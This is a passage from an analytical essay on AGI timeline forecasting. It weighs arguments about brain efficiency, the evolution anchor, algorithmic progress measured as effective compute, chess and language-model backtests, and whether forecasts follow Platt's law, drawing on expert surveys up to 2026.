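Cannell also answers the arguments from speed and precision. A brain that ran a thousand times faster would use about a thousand times the power, or 10 kilowatts, and would have to get rid of the heat. He thinks the slowness is worthwhile because it lets the brain use a huge memory all at once. A 2021 graphics processor could do about as many operations per second as the brain, by his estimate, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. Artificial networks seem to need only 5 to 8 bits of precision per parameter to learn well,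 and direct measurements put synapses at around 5 bits, so exact 16-bit sums would be unnecessary.

In April 2023 Cannell repeated the case in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where he called Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth" on the subject. DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Cannell's estimate implies about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication on an analogue device, but the multiplication can also be done digitally. A digital multiplication has to dissipate energy only when it erases bits, and DaemonicSigil put the minimum at less than 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times lower.

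Two days later a reader posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The reader found DaemonicSigil's rebuttal unconvincing and thought DaemonicSigil had fallen back on the weaker claim that reversible computers might beat Cannell's limits. Such computers avoid erasing information and so escape Landauer's minimum, but they are exotic, and Cannell had said that his limits covered only conventional machines.

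Open Philanthropy had asked the physicist Jess Riedel about the same question while Carlsmith was estimating the brain's speed. *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) records his opinion that the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit. His example was the signal that makes a leg kick. The nerve uses far more energy than the limit requires for the few bits that specify the movement, partly because a big biological system needs redundancy. Cannell could accept the example, since he counts the energy needed to carry a signal along a wire as part of the minimum. Much of the gap between half a million and ten comes from whether the minimum includes that energy. Cannell's baseline is more useful for predicting conventional chips. Riedel's opinion supports Yudkowsky's general claim that the brain is far from the bare physical minimum, though not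 his specific number.

How close the brain comes to the physical limit on energy efficiency matters less for AGI than the intensity of the argument suggests. Another commenter told Cannell that he had shown only that the brain uses little energy per operation, when the question was how many operations a mind needs. A brain could run at the physical limit and still spend most of its operations on work that a better design would skip. It could also waste energy on every operation even if no design could do the same work with fewer. *Brain Efficiency* lists the efficiency of the brain's software as a separate measure and does not directly address it. Yudkowsky contributed to the confusion by using the energy figure to support a claim about computation.

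Cannell argues that if physics leaves few economical ways to build an intelligent machine, engineers who want cheap designs will end up with something like a brain, which uses similar amounts of computation and data. That would make the brain a good guide to R and answer Yudkowsky's claim that machines will use computation differently. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he adds that intelligence comes from a simple general learning method and an enormous amount of training, and that researchers had worked out much of the method by the 1990s. He estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over 30 years and expects AGI to need roughly as much training as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

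A critic of Yudkowsky who trusts the brain as a guide even more than Cotra does estimates that AGI needs much less computation than her lowest anchor, which has a median of 10^28 FLOP. His prediction is hard to test, though, because the same essay describes existing language models as AGI that can write poems and code but struggles to multiply.

Several readers thought efficiency hardly mattered anyway, since a company could build a machine the size of a factory. One argued that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but it can't carry passengers or fly as fast. Cannell agreed that energy would not be a tight constraint on early AGI, and said only that it would become a larger part of the cost.

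### What evolution can show

Evolution is evidence about how much computation it takes to find an intelligent design, whereas the brain is evidence about how much it takes to run one. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and Cotra estimates that nervous systems performed about 10^41 FLOP along the way. The argument from evolution is that this much computation ought to be enough for engineers too, because they can imitate the process and also use insight, which evolution lacks. Karnofsky states the key premise when he says he thinks people can use computation "at least as intelligently as evolution did".

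Cotra also relies on evolution to support her model's assumption that training a big enough network would work at all. She based this assumption on the feasibility of local search, which makes small changes to a design and keeps those that help. Natural selection and the training of neural networks are both local searches.

Yudkowsky says the 10^43 operations in his dialogue are irrelevant, because people who invent AI architectures will use computation so differently that there is no point in comparing the totals. He also says he thought the figure absurdly high when he came across it in about 2006, as its main appeal was that its believers didn't need any idea how to design a mind. These two responses are in tension, since someone who knows that a number is much too high knows something about the answer. Karnofsky thinks it reasonable to reject 10^43 as a median but finds it hard to understand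 how it could have no relevance at all.

Adam Shimi, who had spent some time working out what Yudkowsky meant, gave his interpretation under Karnofsky's reply. In his reading, evolution and human research are two paths through a space of possible designs that start in different places, follow different rules, and may not lead to the same region. Shimi thought the burden of proof was on forecasters to show that the paths are connected before using the computation one requires to estimate what the other requires. He accepted that the computation needed to simulate all of evolution in enough detail would be an upper limit. But he thought the number was so large, and the necessary level of detail so unclear, that it was no use for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

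Karnofsky answered that evolution is a minor part of Bio Anchors and serves mainly as an upper limit. He argued that the differences between evolution and AI research do not refute the guess that AI research, as the cleverer process, will need no more computation than evolution did. He admitted that the comparison involves a lot of guesswork. He also denied that the evolution estimate was too big to matter, since that anchor alone implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

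Cannell raised a different objection to Shimi's reading. He argued that researchers know about brains and copy them, so their path is correlated with evolution's, and the burden of proof falls on those who deny it. Shimi replied that borrowing ideas from the brain is still a very human way of searching and nothing like natural selection.

Karnofsky has the stronger argument on the evolution anchor. The claim that engineers will need no more computation than evolution used doesn't require the two paths to be similar, as long as engineers could follow evolution's path if they had to. Shimi's reading is a stronger objection to the anchors based on brain-sized networks, which get 65% of Cotra's weight. Those anchors assume that a machine's size and training will follow from facts about the brain.

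The evolutionary argument is weakest in its assumption that engineers could repeat what evolution did. Evolution had a planet on which to test its designs, whereas engineers would have to build or simulate the tests, which Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP leaves out. Erdil's much larger estimate for the whole Earth starts from all the solar energy reaching the planet and converts it into FLOP at Landauer's limit. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposes using the rate at which a human brain or body turns energy into FLOP instead, because most of that energy went through much less efficient processes. The size of this correction depends on how far the brain is from the limit, which Cannell and Yudkowsky dispute. The page also advises readers to be sceptical of the whole framework.

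A deeper worry is that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set this out in a 2012 paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Creatures who can ask how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so the fact that it evolved here doesn't show that it was likely. Suppose evolution ran on a million planets, used 10^41 FLOP on each, and produced intelligence on only one. The inhabitants of that planet would calculate that evolving intelligence took 10^41 FLOP, but an engineer who repeated the process from the start would need about 10^47 on average to succeed. In Cotra's model, nobody could afford that much computation by 2100.

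Shulman and Bostrom looked for ways to rescue the argument, including evidence from the timing of major steps in evolution and from abilities that evolved more than once. They concluded that whether it can be rescued depends partly on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. An ability that evolved separately in animals that are not our ancestors is useful evidence, because we would exist even if it had not evolved in them.

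Cannell's survey of brains includes a case of this kind, in which primates, whales and elephants evolved very large brains separately. Humans have about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion, and elephants have about 6 billion, though an elephant's whole brain has some 250 billion neurons to our 80 billion. Evolution does not seem to have needed much luck to enlarge brains once there were mammals. But the three groups share an ancestor that was already a mammal, so we can't infer from their histories how lucky the earlier steps were. The same is true of the last step, since only one of the three developed language and the culture that goes with it.

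The worry about luck applies to the evolution anchor, and to Cotra's use of it to argue that about 90% of her probability should lie at or below 10^41 FLOP. The amount of computation a human brain uses is the same whether or not evolution was lucky to find the design.

### A requirement that slides between two anchors

Although Yudkowsky rejects biological anchors, he suggests a way to use them less badly. He starts with two estimates, the computation it took for evolution to produce brains and the computation it takes to run a single brain. He places the computation people need for AGI somewhere between the two, and says it moves towards the lower estimate as they learn more.

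Yudkowsky argues that people knew so little about AI in 1960 that, even with an unlimited computer, their quickest way to AGI might have been to evolve programs in a vast competition, which would have taken 10^43 operations. By 2020, in his account, they had gradient descent, which finds good programs far more efficiently, and the requirement had fallen by about ten orders of magnitude, towards the computation used by one brain. He expects it to keep falling, because researchers benefit from finding methods that need less computation.

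Yudkowsky admits that this is a clever argument for people whose mistakes he can't all correct. His own reference point is an imaginary textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. He warns against plotting the decline and reading a date off it, since some researchers may already know things that the forecaster doesn't.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who commented on the dialogue, thought that Bio Anchors already did what Yudkowsky was recommending. Cotra's anchors range from the computation used in a lifetime's learning to that used in all of evolution, and her estimate of the requirement falls each year. The main difference is that Cotra treats the range as uncertainty about a fixed fact, how much computation AGI would need with 2020 methods, and then lowers that amount at a steady rate. Yudkowsky thinks the requirement itself falls through the range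 over time, and that how far it has fallen depends on what people have discovered.

The two sides differ less in their numbers than in their rhetoric. A fall of ten orders of magnitude in sixty years means the requirement halved about every 1.8 years, while Cotra assumed two to three years. If the requirement was 10^33 in 2020 and kept falling at the faster rate, the computation affordable under her projections of price and spending would reach it in about 2039, six years earlier than in the worked example for her medium-horizon anchor. If the 10^33 were wrong by a factor of ten, that date would move by about two and a half years. Yudkowsky would reject this calculation because it assumes that knowledge accumulates smoothly. He thinks it comes in jumps from one kind of method to another, and that nobody outside the laboratories can predict when the next jump will come.

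## Whether new methods can be counted as extra computation

Bio Anchors forecasts as far as 2100, which leaves time for many such jumps. Cotra treats every improvement in method as a reduction in the computation needed to train transformative AI. If she is right, a new kind of AI only changes the date at which that training becomes affordable. Yudkowsky thinks a new kind of AI will use computation in a way that her model doesn't describe, so nobody can express its effect as that kind of reduction.

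### Effective compute

Effective compute is computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If better methods halve the required computation every *h* years, a training run of C FLOP in year *t* is worth

effective compute = C × 2^((t − 2020)/h)

in FLOP of 2020. Eleven years contain 4.4 halvings of two and a half years each, and 2^4.4 is about 21, which is why the 10^28 FLOP affordable in 2031 is worth about 2 × 10^29. Cotra divides the requirement by this factor instead of multiplying the computation, which gives the same date.

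Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm as the FLOP the old algorithm needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the FLOP the new one needs to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the gain vary with the size of the training run. It defines a function f such that the new algorithm performs as well with C/f(C) FLOP as the old one does with C FLOP.

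Effective compute replaces that function with a single number, which requires several assumptions:

- The old method can match the new one if it gets enough computation. If its performance levels off first, f has no value at that point.
- The gain is the same at every scale, so a forecaster can measure it on a small task and apply it to a training run a billion times larger.
- Gains from separate improvements multiply. A method that saves a factor of two and another that saves a factor of three together save a factor of six.

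The best-known measurement when Cotra wrote came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they re-implemented 15 popular models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold, so effective compute had doubled every 16 months. The result is sensitive to the choice of benchmark and performance level. It also measures how much less computation new methods need to reach an old result, whereas a forecaster who works in 2020 FLOP needs to know how much more computation old methods would need to reach a new result. The two factors are equal only if the gain from new methods does not depend on scale.

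### Two backtests

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tests the assumption by applying Cotra's halving time to the past. He argues that, if the assumption holds, someone should have been able to build a language model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, using only techniques from before the Transformer and about twice GPT-2's computation. GPT-2 uses the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. By the same reasoning, someone should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

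He doesn't show his arithmetic, but his factors are consistent with Cotra's range of halving times. He adds that the model implies a roughly 50-fold gain between 2006 and 2021.

| Period | Halving every 3 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 2 years | Yudkowsky's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 (GPT-2) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 | about 2 |
| 2006 to 2016 (AlphaGo) | 10 | 16 | 32 | 8 to 16 |
| 2006 to 2021 | 32 | 64 | 181 | about 50 |

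For Go, Yudkowsky used the slower part of the range. The faster part would raise his multiple from 16 to 32, which hardly helps the model, because he doubts that any such multiple would have been enough. In 2006 researchers could not train networks with many layers, because the signals that tell each layer how to change shrank to almost nothing or grew far too large as they passed through the network. His other example from the period is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. He says the team didn't train one larger model because nobody then had a standard way to put in much more computation and get a better result.

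Cotra has a partial defence, because her requirement allows researchers two to five years to work out how to use the computation. A team with AlphaGo's hardware in 2006 would probably have found some of the tricks that made deep networks trainable, and Yudkowsky rules this out by freezing the techniques on a fixed date. But the more discoveries she counts as part of the old method, the less her figure reflects the methods of 2020 as they were.

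### Whether old methods run out

Shulman's claim that hardware has contributed more to progress than software runs into the same difficulty. His evidence included the tests of old software on new hardware, the arrival of graphics processors for general computing, and the end of clock speed gains from smaller transistors. He thought the case for hardware was even stronger if it also gets credit for software that only became useful on bigger machines.

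Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned whether new methods can be counted as extra computation. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the classic way for a game program to search ahead, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computation. She also asked whether support vector machines, a statistical method from before deep learning, could match the best image classifiers, and whether a chatbot of any size built like Eliza, which gave scripted replies in the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3.

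Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered with a model in which old methods do run out:

1. Each algorithm has a range of computation within which adding more makes it better. Above that range, the returns diminish steeply.
2. Inside the small range of an old algorithm, a new algorithm performs only somewhat better.
3. New algorithms mostly help by having a much larger range, and they also turn computation into performance more efficiently.
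4. So new algorithms let performance keep rising with computation in the way it did at smaller scales.

Yudkowsky would accept much of this. He says in the dialogue that one could have guessed early on that support vector machines would never lead to AGI, because they could not make use of more and more computation. But Xu thinks a forecaster can extrapolate the best performance available for a given amount of computation, because it improves smoothly even though no single method does.

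Kosoy found this suspicious, since she saw no reason for the relation to hold across very different algorithms. She also pointed out that if 2020 algorithms level off before they reach transformative AI, no amount of computation would be enough to get there with them, and "2020-equivalent FLOP" has no meaning. Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods, and that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. To the extent that this is true, it answers Kosoy's second objection, because the unit has meaning if even one 2020 method would work with a finite amount of computation. Xu thought the main problem was estimating the 2020 requirement, which might go as badly wrong as an estimate in watts.

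Kokotajlo nevertheless thought Cotra's halving time was too long. In his view, it accounts for ordinary incremental progress but leaves out the more important ideas that arrive about once a decade.

### Old and new chess programs

Chess lets researchers test old software on new machines and new software on old ones. Christiano asked for such tests in July 2021, and the LessWrong author Hippke ran many of them. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano used Hippke's data to compare Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, from 2016.

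A team with modern software could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. A team with modern hardware and old software could have won for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent. By this measure, hardware contributed much more than software. But if the target is the standard of play in 2015, software contributed far more, because nobody can scale the old programs up to that standard. Christiano concluded that the relevant measure depends on the question. He thought the factor of 50 was relevant to how much of a lead a project would get from twenty years of other people's software progress.

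Hippke's measurements show why the answer depends on the target. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke gave Stockfish 8 less and less computation and recorded its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. At 17.5 million positions per move, halving the computation lowered its rating by 14 points. The last halving, to about 4,300 positions per move, lowered it by 335. A program near the top of its range therefore gains very little from more hardware, as in Xu's model.

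For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tested whether an older program could match a newer one if given more computation, which is the direction of Yudkowsky's argument. An old program called Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish, so Hippke could not estimate the gap. He had more success comparing the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed about 32 times the computation to match the 2021 version, while processors at a similar price had become only eight times faster. Eight times the computation closed 30% to 50% of the gap in rating, so Hippke attributed the other 50% to 70% to better algorithms.

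The 50-fold saving at the 1995 level took about twenty years, which means the computation needed halved every three and a half years. The 32-fold saving took eight years, a halving every 1.6 years. Cotra's halving time of two to three years lies between them, and there is no halving time for Fritz at the 2015 level. The comparisons cover different periods and programs, but they suggest that a rate measured at an old level of performance can badly understate how far an old method is from a new one.

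Shulman also noted that new programs do poorly on old hardware in the same data, which he took as support for Christiano's view that much software work consists of adapting to bigger machines. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that modern Stockfish beats historical programs given the same resources, except on old computers with too little memory to load it. Hippke's old-against-new results also come from games of 30 seconds or less. When Christiano first proposed the tests in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a commenter doubted that people could learn much from them about AI as a whole, because chess is far from a typical problem.

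### Experiments on language models

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran experiments similar to Yudkowsky's GPT-2 backtest, with funding from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. One of the colleagues, Neil Thompson, had written some of the earlier studies that Shulman cited to Kosoy.

They first trained a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. For each change, they measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. The largest gain was a factor of 1.87, from a change in how the network rescales the numbers passing through it. A newer way of marking the position of words reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer rule for changing the size of the training steps reduced it by a factor of less than 1.05.

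If the gains measured separately had multiplied, a Transformer with four older components would have needed 3.55 times as much computation, but the one the researchers built needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a memory from each word to the next. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. For each design, they fitted the curve

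loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text, C is the training compute and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as computation grows and its advantage widens. At the easier of two levels of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the computation. At the harder level it needed 29 times as much. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements made little difference to how it scales.

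Extending the curves to 2017 budgets gives an advantage of about a factor of 77. Gundlach and colleagues also list two earlier estimates for the move from LSTM to Transformer, a factor of 60 and a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. All of these far exceed the factor of two that Yudkowsky derived from Cotra's rate, so his GPT-2 backtest does show that a steady halving misses such a change. Most of the progress that the researchers could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from a few changes like this. They estimate a total gain of a factor of 3,360 at 2023 budgets, and the move to the Transformer makes up 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest came from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

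The same experiments count against Yudkowsky's stronger claim that the old method can't be compared with the new one. The LSTM kept improving over the whole range tested, and the floor, fitted separately for each design, came out close to 1.9 for both. At least at these sizes, a finite amount of extra computation makes up for the LSTM's inferiority. A factor of 77 is a little over six halvings, or about sixteen years of progress at the middle of Cotra's range. In her model, an unexpected saving of that size would bring forward the date when training becomes affordable by about five years while spending is still growing quickly. That is a serious error, but the forecast's spread of decades is wide enough to cover it.

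The direction of Gundlach and colleagues' result is more certain than the size of any one factor. They fitted their curves to runs starting at 10^16 FLOP and extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a million times larger. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way gives a total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves anchored to the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

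It also supports Shulman, because if a design's advantage grows with the size of the run, some of what looks like algorithmic progress is a consequence of larger budgets. A commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* had similarly argued that researchers find better algorithms by using a great deal of computation on experiments, and that algorithmic progress will stop once computation stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues agree that limits on computation could slow algorithmic progress substantially. In Cotra's model, methods improve at the same rate whether or not anyone can afford larger runs.

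The rate also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, with budgets growing as they have in the past, the efficiency of modern Transformers rises by 63% a year relative to the LSTM even if nobody changes the design, but does not rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Cotra starts from the methods of 2020, which already used Transformers, so a rate measured against older designs doesn't show how fast the requirement will fall from there. It could fall more slowly or more quickly than she assumed.

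### Mixture of experts

Yudkowsky used mixture of experts as an example of a future change in method. In this technique, a network consists of many sub-networks, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The example illustrated how engineers might one day train slices of a brain-sized network on fewer examples. Yudkowsky said he didn't mainly expect the technique to go anywhere, and thought something else was more likely to become the next small trend. He said that if he had thought it promising, he wouldn't have drawn attention to it, because he didn't want AGI to arrive sooner.

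His guess about the technique was wrong. Google described Gemini 1.5 as a mixture-of-experts model in 2024, and Meta adopted the design for Llama 4 in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Cotra assumed that a network does between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, but DeepSeek-V3 does about 0.1, counting one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses. This is a mild case of what Yudkowsky predicted, a method that uses computation differently from the one Cotra modeled.

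Mixture of experts seems to have reduced the computation needed for training only slightly. After reviewing the published comparisons, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at a factor of two or less. Yudkowsky had said that even a modest change like this would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut the computation needed by more than half over two years. Mixture of experts did not meet that condition. The estimate is uncertain, partly because the technique is hard to study on a small budget. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* left a full mixture-of-experts design out of its experiments because implementing and testing one was not feasible. Newer ways of increasing the number of experts might also bring gains that grow with scale.

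Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, fit Yudkowsky's description better. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to using ten times the computation in the main phase of training. At Cotra's rate, better methods would take about eight years to save that much. Reasoning models also need much more computation each time someone runs them, which a single figure for training compute leaves out.

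## Platt's law and the forecast that is always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also distrusted Cotra's forecast because it fit Platt's law, which holds that every forecast of strong AI puts it thirty years away. Her 2020 report gave a median of about 2050. If forecasters settle on thirty years whatever the evidence, then even when a careful report reaches the same answer, its date may come from that habit rather than from its calculations.

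### Where the law comes from

Yudkowsky traces the law to *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, presented at a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, basing the date on the steady growth of computer hardware. He added that Charles Platt had told him privately that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years.

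Platt's remark is weaker than the law. He complained that enthusiasts had been repeating themselves since the early 1960s. Yudkowsky's version covers "any AI forecast" and puts the predicted arrival of AI thirty years away.

Vinge brought up the remark because it exposed a flaw in his own wording. Anyone who says "within thirty years" can keep saying it forever without being wrong. So he also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is 12 to 37 years ahead. Yudkowsky conjectures that the thirty years in the abstract was a deliberate joke at Vinge's expense, though he admits that only Vinge could confirm this. He thinks Vinge should be judged by the range. The thirty years ran out in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but the range extends to 2030.

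### What Yudkowsky does with it

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character Eliezer twice asks OpenPhil whether the report puts AGI about thirty years away, before hearing its forecast. When OpenPhil later mentions that the model includes a parameter for algorithmic progress, Eliezer replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let it hit thirty years so exactly.

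The accusation is that people settle on a date that sounds reasonable, and that a model with many uncertain inputs lets them reach it without noticing. Cotra's model does leave room for this. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed alone could move the medium-horizon crossing anywhere between 2034 and 2060, and Cotra weighted the anchors by judgement. A forecaster who already felt that 2050 was about right could have reached it with inputs that all looked reasonable. But she could have reached 2035 or 2065 just as easily, and Yudkowsky's only evidence that Cotra adjusted her model toward a date she already favored is the date she reached.

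One commenter under the dialogue thought a date that sounded reasonable could be useful because many well-read people assumed AGI was a century away. The commenter expected these people to find a report with a median in keeping with Platt's law respectable enough to read, and thought its smaller anchors might persuade them to put more probability on earlier years.

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that the estimate stayed at thirty years despite new evidence. Thirty years had sounded reasonable in the 1980s, and it still did in 2020, when he thought "the air is filling up with AI smoke". He predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biology-inspired estimate that puts AGI thirty years away.

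Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character answers that a sound method might have pointed to 2050 in whatever year somebody tried it, and claims that the report tries to show this. A forecaster who follows Platt's law always puts AI about thirty years away, so her predicted date moves a year later every year. Cotra's model instead extrapolates curves that cross in a particular year, so if the trends hold, the predicted date stays the same as it gets closer. We can therefore test whether the law describes a forecaster by checking her later predictions. Two years after the draft, Cotra's median was 2040, which was eighteen years away.

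### The earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky presents Bio Anchors as the latest in a series of similar failed forecasts, but hardly any of them put AI thirty years away.

| Forecast | Year made | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as Yudkowsky renders him | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec, as commenters quote his book | 1988 | 2028 | 40 |
| Vinge, abstract | 1993 | by 2023 | up to 30 |
| Vinge, body | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
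| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil, for hardware | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| Cotra, as Yudkowsky rounds her | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |

Moravec has two rows because Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what he predicted. In Yudkowsky's scene, Moravec expects strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach the 10 trillion operations per second that he attributed to the brain. Christiano thought this uncharitable and quoted Moravec's book, in which Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would be fast enough by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast that AI would have large effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad margins.

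Another reader found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68, which gives 2028. One who had skimmed the book reported that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. The page they quoted describes robots that reason astonishingly better than people but are similar to them in perception and movement. Going by these quotations, Moravec expected one very expensive machine to have enough computing power in 2010, but expected human-equivalent machines a good deal later. Yudkowsky's best example of a failed forecast is therefore less clearly a failure than his dialogue suggests.

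As Yudkowsky tells it, Kurzweil's forecast was also about hardware. Kurzweil calculated that matching the brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would do this in 2023. He then continued the curve to 2049, when $1,000 would buy ten billion times the computing power of a brain, and to 2059, when the same power would cost one cent. After the talk, Yudkowsky asked why Moore's law should stay on track for decades after machines had matched people, since such machines could think thousands of times faster and speed up chip design. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep it on track. Yudkowsky came away thinking that Kurzweil treated the graph as the cause of progress, when it only records what human researchers achieve. That is a weakness in the long-range part of the forecast, but it does not affect the 2023 date.

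The anonymous estimate of 10^43 operations from about 2006 is not an instance of Platt's law and has no row in the table, because it came with no date for AGI. As Yudkowsky remembers it, the person who made the estimate concluded only that AGI was not coming any time soon. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky suspects that this person meant the figure as a loose upper limit.

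### Testing the law on larger samples

Kokotajlo thought much of the disagreement depended on whether the law was true, and pointed to a dataset of past predictions from AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, drew Platt's law on the chart and found it "pretty much empirically validated", at least for a law made half in jest. Charlie Steiner saw decent data only from 1994 onwards, with a median forecast of about 35 years, and noted that the kind of people in the sample had changed over that time.

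Karnofsky looked at the same chart and disagreed, so Barnett fitted a line to it using ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. The line implied that a forecast made in 2020 should put AGI more than thirty years ahead, which supported Karnofsky. But because the method squares errors, a single forecast 300 years off the line counts as much as a hundred forecasts that are 30 years off. Barnett then dropped every forecast beyond 2100, a cut he called super arbitrary, and the result no longer looked "absolutely horrible" for the law. The median forecast was 25 years out.

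Neither fit is strong evidence, because the first depends on a few people who named very distant dates and the second excludes people whose forecasts didn't match the law. The median is a better guide because one extreme forecast hardly changes it. It supports a rule of roughly 25 years, though individual forecasts vary widely.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions and found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The experts' predictions also contradicted one another considerably, and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. This is a stronger objection to expert forecasts than Platt's law, because it concerns their accuracy and not only how far ahead they place AI.

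Forecasters may favour a particular number of years because they predict AI within their own lifetimes, a pattern called the Maes–Garreau law. If the law held, older people would predict nearer dates. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI, which is practically none. Forecasters of all ages could still share a sense of what sounds reasonable.

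### What AI researchers have said since 2016

The collections above mix forecasts from people who answered different questions in different decades. Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions stayed almost identical across the first three rounds, so the answers are comparable. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the date by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in each of the four rounds, including the one AI Impacts published in September 2026.

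| Survey taken | Year of 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between their first forecast and 2024, these researchers' predicted date went from 45 years away to 18. Eight years of that change came from the passage of time, which alone would have left the date 37 years away. The other nineteen came from moving the date earlier, nearly all of it after 2022. If the researchers had followed Platt's law, with 45 years in place of thirty, their 2024 forecast would have been 2069.

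Yudkowsky could find some support in the earlier survey rounds. Between 2016 and 2022, language models went from curiosities to GPT-3, yet researchers moved their forecast date by only two years. Even then, the date stayed nearly fixed while the number of years remaining shrank, which fits a stable estimate better than Platt's law. The date moved quickly after 2022, so the forecast does respond to evidence, even if one thinks it responds too slowly.

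The trend is more reliable than the level of each number. Respondents give several pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps involve judgement calls. That may be why *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, implies 2060 for the previous survey, while Portfolio gives 2059. The latest round analysed responses from 1,580 of the 19,874 people invited, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

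The wording of the question matters far more than any of this. When the same survey asked when machines could automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 74 years ahead instead of 18. The researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. An easier definition produces earlier dates. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years. The sample is small, but if forecasts were pulled towards thirty years strongly enough to discredit a model, the pull ought to be visible somewhere in these results, and by 2026 it isn't.

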